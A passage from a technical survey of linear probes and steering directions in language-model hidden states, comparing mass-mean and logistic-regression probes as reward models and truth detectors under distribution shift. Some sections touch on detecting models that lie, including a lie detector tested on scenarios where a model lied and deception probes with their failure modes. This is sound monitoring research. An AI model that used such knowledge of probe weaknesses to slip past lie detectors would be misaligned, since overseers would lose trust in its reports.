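| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
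| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

On the four truth datasets, mass-mean had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gap was wide in the 13B model but much smaller in the 70B model, where logistic regression sometimes did better.

The mass-mean and logistic-regression probes had very similar accuracy on the same Spanish statements, so this advantage did not extend to classification. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish, but it cut the mass-mean direction's effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26.

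The last row shows most clearly that a direction can have a strong effect on a model's answers and still be a bad reward model for other data. Its directions come from the nonfactual control text, which produced poor truth probes, but the mass-mean version still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because true Spanish statements are also much more probable than false ones.

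#### How the length of the push affects the comparison

Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that, by the probe's own score, it moves the average false training statement to the average true one. For a probe direction $w$, the push is

$$\theta_w = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

For the mass-mean probe, the push is $\delta$ itself. For any other direction $w$, the push is shorter by a factor equal to the cosine between $w$ and $\delta$.

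Suppose the model's later layers extract truth from the activation $h$ through some linear score $r \cdot h$. Adding the mass-mean vector $\delta$ to $h$ changes this score by $r \cdot \delta$. For any $r$, this change equals the gap between the average scores of true and false training statements. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the later layers extract truth along the mass-mean direction.

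In the 13B model, pushing activations along the logistic-regression direction $w$ had a much weaker effect than pushing them along the mass-mean direction $\delta$. The model therefore probably does not read truth along $w$, because both pushes would then change its score by $w \cdot \delta$ and have the same effect. If it read truth along $\delta$ instead, the logistic-regression push would have only $\cos^2(w, \delta)$ of the mass-mean effect, or 16% for a cosine of 0.4. These calculations are approximate because the later layers are not linear.

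Sometimes the two directions are too similar for the choice between them to matter. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty.

### What the mean difference guarantees

Nora Belrose proved two results about the mean difference in a 2023 post for EleutherAI. One concerns every linear predictor $\beta \cdot h + a$ that is useful, in the sense that its loss is lower than that of the best constant prediction. For the logistic loss and other common classification losses, every such predictor satisfies

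$$\beta \cdot \delta > 0$$

The proof is by contradiction. If $\beta \cdot \delta$ were zero or negative, positive examples would score no higher on average than negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with its class average would not raise the expected loss. Given that ordering, replacing both averages with the overall average would not raise it either, so a constant would do at least as well as the predictor.

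Conversely, any direction with a positive inner product with $\delta$ becomes useful with a suitable scale and threshold. This condition is weak, since a random direction has an even chance of meeting it.

The other result concerns steering when the model's own direction $\beta$ is unknown. Among all directions $u$ of length 1, the mean difference has the best worst-case effect over all useful predictors:

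$$\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert} = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\ \inf_{\beta}\ u \cdot \beta$$

This is because any useful $\beta$ has a part along $\delta$, which always points the same way as $\delta$, and a part orthogonal to it, which can be anything. If a push has any orthogonal component, some useful $\beta$ will make it move the model's score in the wrong direction. In the earlier two-number example with $\delta = (2, 0)$, if the model reads $\beta = (1, 3)$, a push along the covariance-corrected direction $(5, -4)$ changes the score by $5 - 12 = -7$, while a push along $\delta$ changes it by $+2$. The guarantee for $\delta$ covers only the sign of the effect, and its size can be arbitrarily small.

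Neither result shows that a mass-mean probe classifies better after a shift, because both use the mean difference $\delta$ and labels of a single dataset. On target data with mean difference $\delta_T$ and normally distributed scores, a mass-mean probe beats chance only if $\delta \cdot \delta_T > 0$. This condition fails for city statements and their negations in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

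If every possible $\delta_T$ had a positive inner product with $\delta$, the steering proof, with the roles of the two vectors exchanged, would show that $\delta$ is the only direction certain to beat chance. But that condition already assumes much of the transfer that needs explaining, and beating chance is a weak guarantee. Belrose leaves the robustness of mass-mean probes under distribution shift to future work.

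### Reflecting hidden states in the Alice and Bob models

Mallen and colleagues ran a different intervention on their models that answer truthfully for Alice and wrongly for Bob. They reflected each hidden state to the opposite side of the average state $\mu$ along a probe direction $w$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - 2\,\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,w$$

If a model uses $w$ to produce its answer, reflecting along $w$ should tend to reverse that answer. Reflecting along mass-mean directions disrupted the models' answers significantly more than reflecting along logistic-regression or LDA directions. Mallen and colleagues think this may help explain why mass-mean probes are more robust.

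However, a reflection moves hidden states further along directions where they vary more, and covariance correction favors directions with little variation. In the two-number example with variance 5 and covariance 4, a reflection along $\delta$ typically moves states nearly twice as far as one along the corrected direction. The mass-mean direction may therefore have a larger effect partly because reflecting along it moves the states further.

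The results by layer don't fit well with the idea that the model uses the direction either. Changing the model's activations had relatively small effects in the middle layers, where mass-mean probes were most robust. Mallen and colleagues suggest that changes at those layers may cause errors that build up through the rest of the network and hide the effect. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, which is a risk with any direction that controls the output.

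Their test that changed only the persona also counts against the explanation. With one hidden state per question, logistic regression recovered 81% of the performance gap and mass-mean 76%, so mass-mean's greater influence on the output did not make it more robust to that shift.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Some probes predict a label well from directions that barely affect the output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used linear regression to predict people's birth years from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the component along the regression direction in one person's hidden state with the same component from another person's. If the model used that direction, its predicted birth decade should have moved towards the other person's.

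Without a penalty, the regression fitted its training data best, but swapping its component left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A regression with an L2 penalty chosen for its effect on the output reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained to change the output reduced it to 6.4.

The unpenalized regression failed because it put large weights on directions in which hidden states hardly vary. Even a tiny correlation with the birth year, possibly from sampling noise, can produce a large weight on such a direction. This supports part of the causal argument, since a heavier penalty removes weight from directions that the model doesn't use. But the effect on the output fell again when the penalty became too heavy. With two classes instead of a range of years, the regression direction approaches the mass-mean direction as the penalty grows, so a moderate penalty may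 give a direction that affects the output more than the mass-mean direction does. Emneby and colleagues did not test distribution shift.

Classification probes can fail in the same way. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering along a logistic-regression direction for errors that spread through a model's reasoning had no more effect than steering along a random direction. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), one direction scored 0.632 in validation, significantly above its null distribution, but removing it had no effect on behavior. Removing another direction, which scored 0.778, reduced answer flips by 4.8 percentage points. So a probe that beats chance doesn't show that the model uses its direction.

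### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker made a fairer comparison by choosing the strength of each push so that all directions had the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. They tested a range of directions from the covariance-corrected direction to mass-mean. A larger $\lambda$ means less correction, and $\tau$ is the average within-class variance.

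In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to mass-mean than the best probes were. Mass-mean was a worse probe than the best directions in the family, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89 at each model's main layer. The table shows how strongly three directions steered truthfulness, with the effect of mass-mean set to 1.

| Model | $\lambda = \tau$ | $\lambda = 10\tau$ | $\lambda = 100\tau$ |
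|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

The directions near $\lambda = \tau$ were the best probes but steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as mass-mean. This confirms that mass-mean's steering advantage is not just due to longer steering vectors. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than mass-mean, but this gain shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same texts.

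Sadeghi and Becker explain the split by distinguishing a probe's weights from the pattern that the probe detects. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the hidden states gives the pattern. For the covariance-corrected direction, the pattern is the mean difference:

$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta \propto \delta$$

A probe's weights tilt away from nuisance features, but steering has to recreate the difference between the two classes, so it works better along the mass-mean direction $\delta$. Mass-mean can therefore be the better steering direction even if the model's later layers read truth through covariance-corrected weights.

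Good steering also doesn't show that a direction is the one the model uses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computed mean differences from seven types of prompt for the same behaviors. The resulting directions differed but steered about equally well overall. Across 36 datasets, steering was more reliable for behaviors whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the mean difference. So probing and steering tend to succeed on the same behaviors, even if their best directions differ.

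Steering directions may also be less stable than probes when transferred between models. Sadeghi and Becker transferred both using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance, while mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target model's steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Some of the loss may come from the maps, and changing the model differs from changing the data. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that directions with more influence on the output are more stable.

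### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues compared directions that detect truth across many domains with directions that work in only one. They found general directions by training a probe on all domains together, removing its direction from the hidden states, and repeating the process. After removing these and other shared directions, they trained probes on single domains. The directions from these probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on others.

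They then steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts change the relative odds by about 5% and 7%. Both effects were larger on questions where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one.

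The direction that detected truth in every domain made answers slightly worse, which is the opposite of what the causal argument would predict. Ying and colleagues suggest that this general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

The test does not settle whether the mass-mean direction transfers because the model uses it. It covers only one small model and no mass-mean directions. Its questions are purely factual, but the general direction also had to detect sycophantic lies, and steering along the sycophancy-specific direction hurt answers even more.

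### A direct test on code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* tests more directly whether the directions a model uses transfer better. The researchers searched for a small set of directions along which swapping components between examples changed a model's verdict on a program. They then trained a probe on only those directions to predict whether the verdict was right, and tested it after a change of language.

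For Qwen3-Coder, these probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75 after the shift, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the full hidden state and 0.48 to 0.61 for probes on random sets of directions. Their lead over the best method that did not use interventions was 0.04. For gpt-oss, no method was significantly ahead.

This result gives the causal argument limited support. The gain came mainly from identifying problems on which the model's verdicts are unreliable, which wouldn't help a reward model choose between two programs for the same problem. The result also doesn't favor mass-mean probes, since the researchers found the directions by intervention.

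### What the explanation can account for

The causal explanation fits one result well. In the Alice and Bob models, the mass-mean direction influenced the output more than the logistic-regression direction did, and it also transferred better from easy to hard questions when the model answered truthfully. But the causal explanation doesn't account for why logistic regression did better in the same models when only the persona changed, or why Marks and Tegmark's probes had similar accuracy despite very different causal effects.

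Covariance could explain the easy-to-hard result even if the mass-mean direction has no causal advantage. Logistic regression's direction tilts away from the mean difference, which usually weakens steering and can also hurt transfer when nuisance features change. Mass-mean could therefore be better at both even if neither advantage caused the other. The evidence so far is too weak to justify choosing a mass-mean reward model on the grounds that its direction steers well.

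An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing directions that are equally far from the mean difference but differ in how strongly they steer the model. If the directions that steer more strongly also ranked answers better on shifted data, that would support the causal explanation. Sadeghi and Becker's method could measure the steering, but they did not test whether their directions transfer to other truthfulness datasets.

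## When does a mass-mean direction fail?

A mass-mean direction fails when the difference between the average good answer and the average bad answer in the source data poorly separates good from bad answers in the target data. That difference may include a spurious cue, or it may change in the target data. Directions with very high variance can mask the signal, and two classes can differ even when their averages are the same. Sometimes the direction still ranks target answers correctly and only the threshold is wrong. Logistic regression handles noisy features better but shares most of the other failures. Better source data often help both methods.

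### A spurious cue in the mean difference

Suppose each hidden state has two coordinates, quality and length. In the source data, good answers average 2 higher in quality and 3 higher in length than bad ones, so $\delta = (2, 3)$. Within each class, quality has a variance of 0.25, length has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. Length is the less reliable way to distinguish good answers from bad, since its gap is 1.5 standard deviations and the quality gap is 4. The mass-mean direction still gives length more weight, because it depends only on the size of the gaps. The covariance-corrected direction divides each gap by that coordinate's variance, which gives $(8, 0.75)$.

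On the source data, AUROC is 0.93 for mass-mean and above 0.99 for the corrected direction. Now suppose that good answers in the target data are shorter by 3, so that the mean difference is $(2, -3)$. The signal-to-noise ratios for mass-mean and the corrected direction become

$$\frac{2\cdot 2 - 3\cdot 3}{\sqrt{4\cdot 0.25 + 9\cdot 4}} = -0.82, \qquad \frac{8\cdot 2 - 0.75\cdot 3}{\sqrt{64\cdot 0.25 + 0.5625\cdot 4}} = 3.22$$

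Mass-mean's AUROC falls to 0.28, while the corrected direction's stays at 0.99. The GENIES shift from short to long preferred responses is a real example of this kind of reversal.

The correction helps here only because length is noisy. Let $a$ be the quality gap and $b$ the length gap, both in standard deviations. After the reversal, the corrected direction's signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

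If the cue is as clean as the signal ($b = a$), the ratio is zero and the probe is no better than chance. If the cue is cleaner, the probe is worse than chance. The table compares the original example with one where length has a variance of only 0.5625, so both gaps are 4 standard deviations wide.

| Length in the target data | Mass-mean, noisy cue | Corrected, noisy cue | Mass-mean, clean cue | Corrected, clean cue |
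|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers longer, as in the source | 0.93 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| No difference | 0.68 | >0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Good answers shorter | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

With a clean cue, both directions look almost perfect on the source data, so a test on held-out source examples gives no warning.

With plenty of Gaussian data and no penalty, logistic regression finds the corrected direction. A penalty brings back part of the mass-mean problem. Adding the average variance of 2.125 to the covariance in the noisy example approximates a fairly heavy penalty. The resulting AUROC is 0.98 on the source data but only 0.56 after the reversal. Sadeghi and Becker found that corrections of about this strength worked best on familiar data, so a developer who tunes the penalty on source data could end up with a probe that relies on the cue.

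#### Balancing or removing the cue

The simplest fix is to choose source data in which good and bad answers have the same average length. The mean difference is then $(2, 0)$, and the mass-mean direction has an AUROC above 0.99 in all three rows of the table, with either kind of cue. Balancing also stops logistic regression from using length to predict the label. But developers can balance only cues that they know about and that occur in the source data.

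If new data are unavailable, one can predict each number in the hidden state from length with a linear regression and subtract the prediction. This can also remove some of the signal. In the noisy example, good answers are also longer, so a regression on all answers together attributes some of the quality to length and cuts the quality gap from 2 to 1.28. Estimating the effect of length within each class avoids this loss.

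When Lee and colleagues regressed out length in their study of hallucinated text, AUROC changed by at most 0.003. The change was small because length alone had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 on their three datasets. The test also involved no distribution shift, so it doesn't show how much regressing out length helps when length is misleading.

The last token can also be a cue. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Without a final period, the last token of each statement is the answer itself, so the difference between the two hidden states includes the difference between two words. In this case, a single direction had an average AUROC of 0.534 across six small models at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet processed the statement. Adding a period made the last token identical in both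 statements and lowered the AUROC to exactly 0.5. Ending every response with the same token is an easy way to take the same precaution with a reward model.

Vicidomini uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the main axis of the differences within pairs. This direction is related to the mass-mean direction but can differ from it when the pair differences vary a lot.

### A mean difference that changes between domains

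A source dataset can be free of obvious cues and still have the wrong mean difference for the target. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal*, model this by splitting the mean difference in each domain $k$ into two parts:

$$\delta_k = s + r_k$$

The vector $s$ is the signal that all domains share, and $r_k$ is a random deviation specific to one domain. In a space with many dimensions, independent random deviations are nearly orthogonal to one another and to $s$. Suppose that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction, that the deviations all have the same length $\lVert r\rVert$, and that the source means are accurate. A mass-mean direction from one domain then has these signal-to-noise ratios:

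$$\text{same domain: } \sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{new domain: } \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2}}$$

If $s$ has length 1.5 and each deviation has length 3, AUROC is 0.99 on the source domain but 0.68 on a new one. A covariance correction would change nothing, because the variance is the same in all directions. Unpenalized logistic regression would find the same direction and fail in the same way.

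Averaging the mean differences of $K$ source domains keeps $s$ and shrinks the squared length of the deviation to $\lVert r\rVert^2/K$. In the example, AUROC on a new domain rises to 0.79 with five source domains and 0.83 with 20. Adding more source domains can't raise it above 0.86, because the target domain's own deviation also separates good from bad answers and can be estimated only from labeled target data.

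Some source domains deserve more weight than others. In this simplified setting, the results of Zhang and colleagues imply that each domain's weight should be proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lVert r_k\rVert^2 + d/n_{k,+} + d/n_{k,-}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n_{k,+}$ and $n_{k,-}$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. The last two terms measure sampling noise in the class means. With 4,096 dimensions and 500 examples per class, they add up to about 16, more than the squared deviation of 9 in the example. So although the mass-mean direction avoids errors in estimating the covariance, it can still suffer from errors in estimating the means.

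The full method adds a covariance correction and uses some labeled target examples. Zhang and colleagues tested it in simulations and on medical data from several sites, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and Parkinson's disease, but not on language models. One of its two versions had the highest accuracy in every reported setting, though not always the same one. On the Parkinson's data, the version that estimates each site's covariance separately was best at two sites but had close to 50% accuracy at the other two.

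#### Other datasets and the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues found that the mean differences of their three datasets were nearly orthogonal, which is consistent with large domain-specific deviations. When they split one of the datasets, TruthfulQA, into halves with different question categories, the mean differences of the two halves had a cosine of about 0.85. Changing the topics within TruthfulQA changed the direction much less than changing the dataset did.

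Logistic regression probes also transferred poorly between these datasets. On Mistral-7B, Lee and colleagues adapted probes from one dataset to another using 500 target examples. The adapted probes averaged an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset.

A small pilot tested a mean difference from prewritten TruthfulQA answers on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance, and the cosine between this mean difference and the one from the generated answers was −0.095. This matters for reward models because developers often have labels for prewritten answers but want to score what a model writes. The pilot covered 817 examples and didn't test whether a logistic-regression probe would transfer.

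#### Affirmative and negated statements

The deviations aren't always random. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, found that the directions separating true from false differ between affirmative statements and statements containing "not". They describe the hidden state of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$h_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity $p_i$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ separates true from false in the same way for both kinds of statement, while the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ reverses for negated ones. They correspond to the shared and reversing parts of the mean difference in the earlier algebra of opposites. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements therefore tends to rank negated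 ones backwards when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Vicidomini measured a severe case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the mean difference from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated mean differences was −0.415, which implies that $t_P$ was about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$ if the two differences had similar lengths.

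Logistic regression can fail just as badly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained logistic-regression probes on affirmative statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. By layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and $t_G$ dominated in later layers. The two-dimensional pattern may therefore be a stage in the model's processing, and choosing a later layer can fix the failure without new data.

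This problem is also smaller in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* fitted mass-mean, logistic-regression and two other kinds of probe to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although success required only an AUROC above 0.5. The differences between the methods were negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards.

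Training on a balanced mix of both kinds of statement removes $t_P$ from the mean difference. In Vicidomini's experiment, the balanced direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements, up from 0.079.

Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector from the two directions, using only simple affirmative and negated statements. The detector was 93.8% accurate in 52 realistic scenarios where a language model lied or told the truth. An earlier summary of their paper, *Truth is Universal*, gives accuracies of 95% for the detector and 79% for logistic regression. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the direction, so this 16-point gap may overstate how much better the detector ranked the answers.

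Balancing polarity removes only the features that reverse with polarity. A commenter suggested that $t_G$ might combine several features and fail on French text, for example. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out, though the direction had worked on new topics, statement types and final tokens. More varied source data reduce the risk, as Liu and colleagues found with over 40 datasets. Ying and colleagues needed labeled examples of sycophantic lies before a single direction worked on those lies too.

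### Directions with very high variance

A tiny component along a very noisy direction can ruin a mass-mean score. Suppose that the first number in the hidden state carries the signal, with a gap of 2 and a variance of 0.25. The second number is irrelevant but has a variance of 100. With 400 examples in each class, the sample means of the second number will typically differ by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{400} + \frac{100}{400}} \approx 0.7$$

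purely by chance. The estimated mass-mean direction is then $(2, 0.7)$. On new data its score has a gap of 4 and a variance of $4 \cdot 0.25 + 0.49 \cdot 100 = 50$, so its AUROC is only 0.66. The first number alone would give more than 0.99.

This failure doesn't require distribution shift, so it also occurs on held-out source data. It probably contributes to the low AUROCs that Sadeghi and Becker found for mass-mean probes on such data. In the example, a covariance correction nearly eliminates the problem by dividing the second weight by 100. Logistic regression with a light penalty does the same. A heavy L2 penalty doesn't prevent the problem, because even a small weight on a high-variance direction can change the score a lot.

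Hidden states often vary most along directions that have little to do with the label. In Lee and colleagues' data, the mean difference accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. On TruthfulQA, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.795 on the five directions with the most variance, compared with 0.926 on five directions chosen using the labels. In Vicidomini's mix of affirmative and negated pairs, the main axis of the pair differences had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and 0.157 with the general truth direction.

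Standardizing each number in the hidden state is a simple fix if the noise is concentrated in a few numbers. Otherwise, shrinkage LDA is a better choice. Deleting the directions with the most variance is another option, but it is risky. In Marks and Tegmark's simple datasets, true and false statements separate along the top two principal components, so deleting those would remove much of the signal.

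Individual examples can dominate too, because a pair whose hidden states are far apart counts for more in the average. Vicidomini checked for this in four small models by rescaling every pair difference to the same length. The new directions had cosines of 0.966 to 0.984 with the old ones, and AUROC rose by at most 0.016. These directions came from an SVD, which weights each difference by the square of its length, so a plain average should be even less sensitive.

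### Classes with the same mean

A mass-mean probe can't distinguish two classes that have the same mean, because the difference between their means is zero. Two classes can have the same mean even when a simple rule separates them perfectly.

Suppose one feature is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and a second is 1 if the prompt asks for a correct answer and −1 if it asks for an incorrect one. A response follows the instruction when the two features match. If all four combinations are equally common, compliant and noncompliant responses both have a mean of $(0, 0)$, so the mass-mean direction is zero. Logistic regression also fails, because no single direction separates the classes. Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't help, since the correct response is better for half the prompts and worse for the other half.

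Adding the product of the two numbers as a third feature solves the problem. The product is 1 for every compliant response and −1 for every other response, so the mean difference becomes $(0, 0, 2)$. A language model may compute such a combination itself, as with the direction $t_P$, which combines a statement's truth with its polarity. The same layer can therefore be unsuitable for one label and ideal for another.

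Balancing the data can also make a mass-mean direction fail. If a layer contained only $t_P$ and no $t_G$, the mean difference between true and false statements would be zero for a balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements, even though true and false would be easy to separate within each kind. Layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes fairly close to this. One could fit a separate direction for each kind of statement or use a later layer.

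Classes can also differ only in spread. If good answers are close to an ideal length and bad ones are equally often too short or too long, the average lengths are the same. A linear probe on length then can't separate the classes, but distance from the average good answer can. Liang and colleagues rank reasoning traces by their distance from the average correct solution, which could detect such a difference.

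#### Outliers that hide a difference

A direction can rank answers better than chance even when both classes have the same mean. Suppose good answers always score 0 along some direction, while 90% of bad answers score −1 and 10% score 9. Both classes average 0, yet the good answer outranks the bad one 90% of the time. Mass-mean gives this direction no weight. Logistic regression also gives it none, whether trained on single answers or on pairs, because the rare large mistakes offset the many small successes in its loss.

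Limiting extreme values would help both methods. Capping the number at 2 lowers the bad answers' average to −0.7, which restores a mean difference. Another option is to rescale each pair difference to the same length before averaging. Rescaling had little effect in Vicidomini's models, which suggests that outliers weren't obscuring much of the mean difference there.

#### How much signal the means miss

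On ordinary factual text, other methods seem to find little that the class means don't already capture. Lee and colleagues compared the variances of factual and hallucinated examples along each class's main directions and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. A small neural network, which can use spread and combinations of features, stayed within 0.002 AUROC of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset. These results are for prewritten text, but Lee and colleagues cite a study by Liang and Wang in which nonlinear probes did better than linear ones at detecting individual hallucinated tokens in generated text.

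Signals can also partly cancel when a dataset mixes different kinds of fact. On CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual claims, Vicidomini's single axis had an AUROC of 0.792 and logistic regression had 0.854. On a mix of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the axis fell to 0.638, while logistic regression fell only to 0.841. The pair differences in the mix probably point in more varied directions, so one axis captures less of them. A mass-mean direction's AUROC might fall less than this axis's did, but Vicidomini did not report a mass-mean result for the mix.

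Low agreement between pair differences can be a warning sign. Braun found that mean differences steered a model more reliably when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. No one has tested whether this agreement also predicts how well a probe ranks answers.

### A ranking that transfers with a threshold that doesn't

A threshold can fail even when the ranking is unchanged. In the example with quality and length, suppose all target answers, good and bad, are longer by 6. The AUROC stays at 0.93 for mass-mean and above 0.99 for the corrected direction. But with the old threshold, which was halfway between the class averages, mass-mean accepts 97% of bad answers, up from 14%, and the corrected direction accepts 14%, up from 2%. Logistic regression fails in the same way, and how badly depends on how much weight it gives to length.

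This matters when a developer uses the score to filter out bad answers, but not when a reward model only compares responses. If the share of good answers has changed, centering the target data may not be safe, but the developer can use a few labeled target examples to set a new threshold.

#### Unequal numbers of examples

The halfway threshold can be wrong without any shift if one class has far fewer examples. Write $\hat\mu_+$ and $\hat\mu_-$ for the estimated means. The threshold is

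$$\tfrac12(\hat\mu_+ - \hat\mu_-)\cdot(\hat\mu_+ + \hat\mu_-) = \tfrac12\big(\lVert\hat\mu_+\rVert^2 - \lVert\hat\mu_-\rVert^2\big)$$

Sampling noise makes both estimated means longer on average, and the mean of the smaller class more so. With a variance of $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the expected error in the threshold is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

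The threshold error can be larger than the gap between the average scores of good and bad answers. For example, a probe might be trained on 100 good and 900 bad examples in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each dimension and a true mean difference of length 3. Its average scores for new good and bad answers would differ by about 9, but its threshold would be about 18 too high. The probe would rank answers with an AUROC of about 0.81 but accept only 3% of the good ones.

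Zhang and colleagues derive the corresponding correction for their covariance-corrected classifiers. In simulations with 200 examples per domain and as few as 30 in one class, the correction removed most of the extra error and came close to the best threshold for the test data. Using equal numbers of good and bad examples also eliminates this error.

#### Changes in scale

The spread of the scores can change as well as their average. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured the vector separating true from false statements in four models, with and without added context. Context changed the vector's direction and generally made it longer. The vectors with and without context were roughly orthogonal in early layers and closer in direction in the middle ones.

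A longer mass-mean vector makes probabilities fitted without context unreliable, even if the ranking of statements stays the same. The old probabilities are too close to 0.5 if only the gap between true and false statements grows, but too close to 0 or 1 if the spread within each class grows by the same factor as the gap. Logistic regression has the same problem because it fits its scale to the source data. Refitting the scale and threshold on labeled target examples corrects both methods.

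#### Strict thresholds

Even a well-placed threshold can miss many good answers when false positives must be rare. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the general truth direction $t_G$ with Bürger and colleagues' method and tested it on 200 new statements in each of 15 models. The median AUROC was 0.96. But at a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, a median of 50% of true ones passed. Letting through 5% of false statements raised that median to 76%.

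These figures are close to the 56% and 80% that normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.96 would give, so they aren't evidence of a flaw in this direction. Any probe with similar scores would miss nearly half of the true statements at the stricter threshold.

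## How should one choose and test a probe for a new reward task?

One should choose the probe that ranks answers best on whole datasets left out of its training, because those datasets are the closest available substitute for an unlabeled target task. The comparison should test mass-mean, logistic-regression and covariance-corrected directions on the same hidden states, and the chosen probe should also outperform a few very simple rules. The gaps between directions are often small, so a reliable comparison needs many answer pairs and many different distribution shifts.

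### Hold out whole datasets

Testing on random examples from the training datasets can badly overstate how well a probe transfers. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained logistic-regression probes to recognize malicious prompts from 18 datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation with random splits, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training in turn. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

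Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could predict the label by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the hidden states with 89% accuracy. For a reward model, each source dataset should therefore contain both good and bad answers, preferably to the same prompts. Mixing the classes doesn't fully solve the problem, because Fomin still found a 12.5-point gap on five datasets that contained both.

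With $K$ source datasets, fit each candidate probe $c$ on all but dataset $k$ and measure its pairwise accuracy $A_k(c)$ on that dataset. After doing this for every $k$, choose the candidate with the highest average:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k(c)$$

One then refits the chosen probe on all $K$ datasets. Each candidate is a combination of method, penalty, layer and token, so that no method benefits from a layer chosen for another. Datasets that share a template or origin should be left out together. Fomin, for example, merged two that used identical system prompts. The split should also imitate the expected shift. If the target problems will be harder than any labeled ones, it makes sense to fit on the easiest labeled problems and validate on the hardest.

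The selected probe's average score overstates its performance because it is the highest of many noisy values. At least one dataset should stay out of the selection and serve as the final test.

Small validation samples also limit what selection can achieve. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on statements that followed an honest or a deceptive instruction, varying the wording of the instructions. Their baseline probe averaged 0.689 AUROC on ten datasets. The probe that did best on small samples from three of those datasets averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results would have given 0.797, but that requires target labels.

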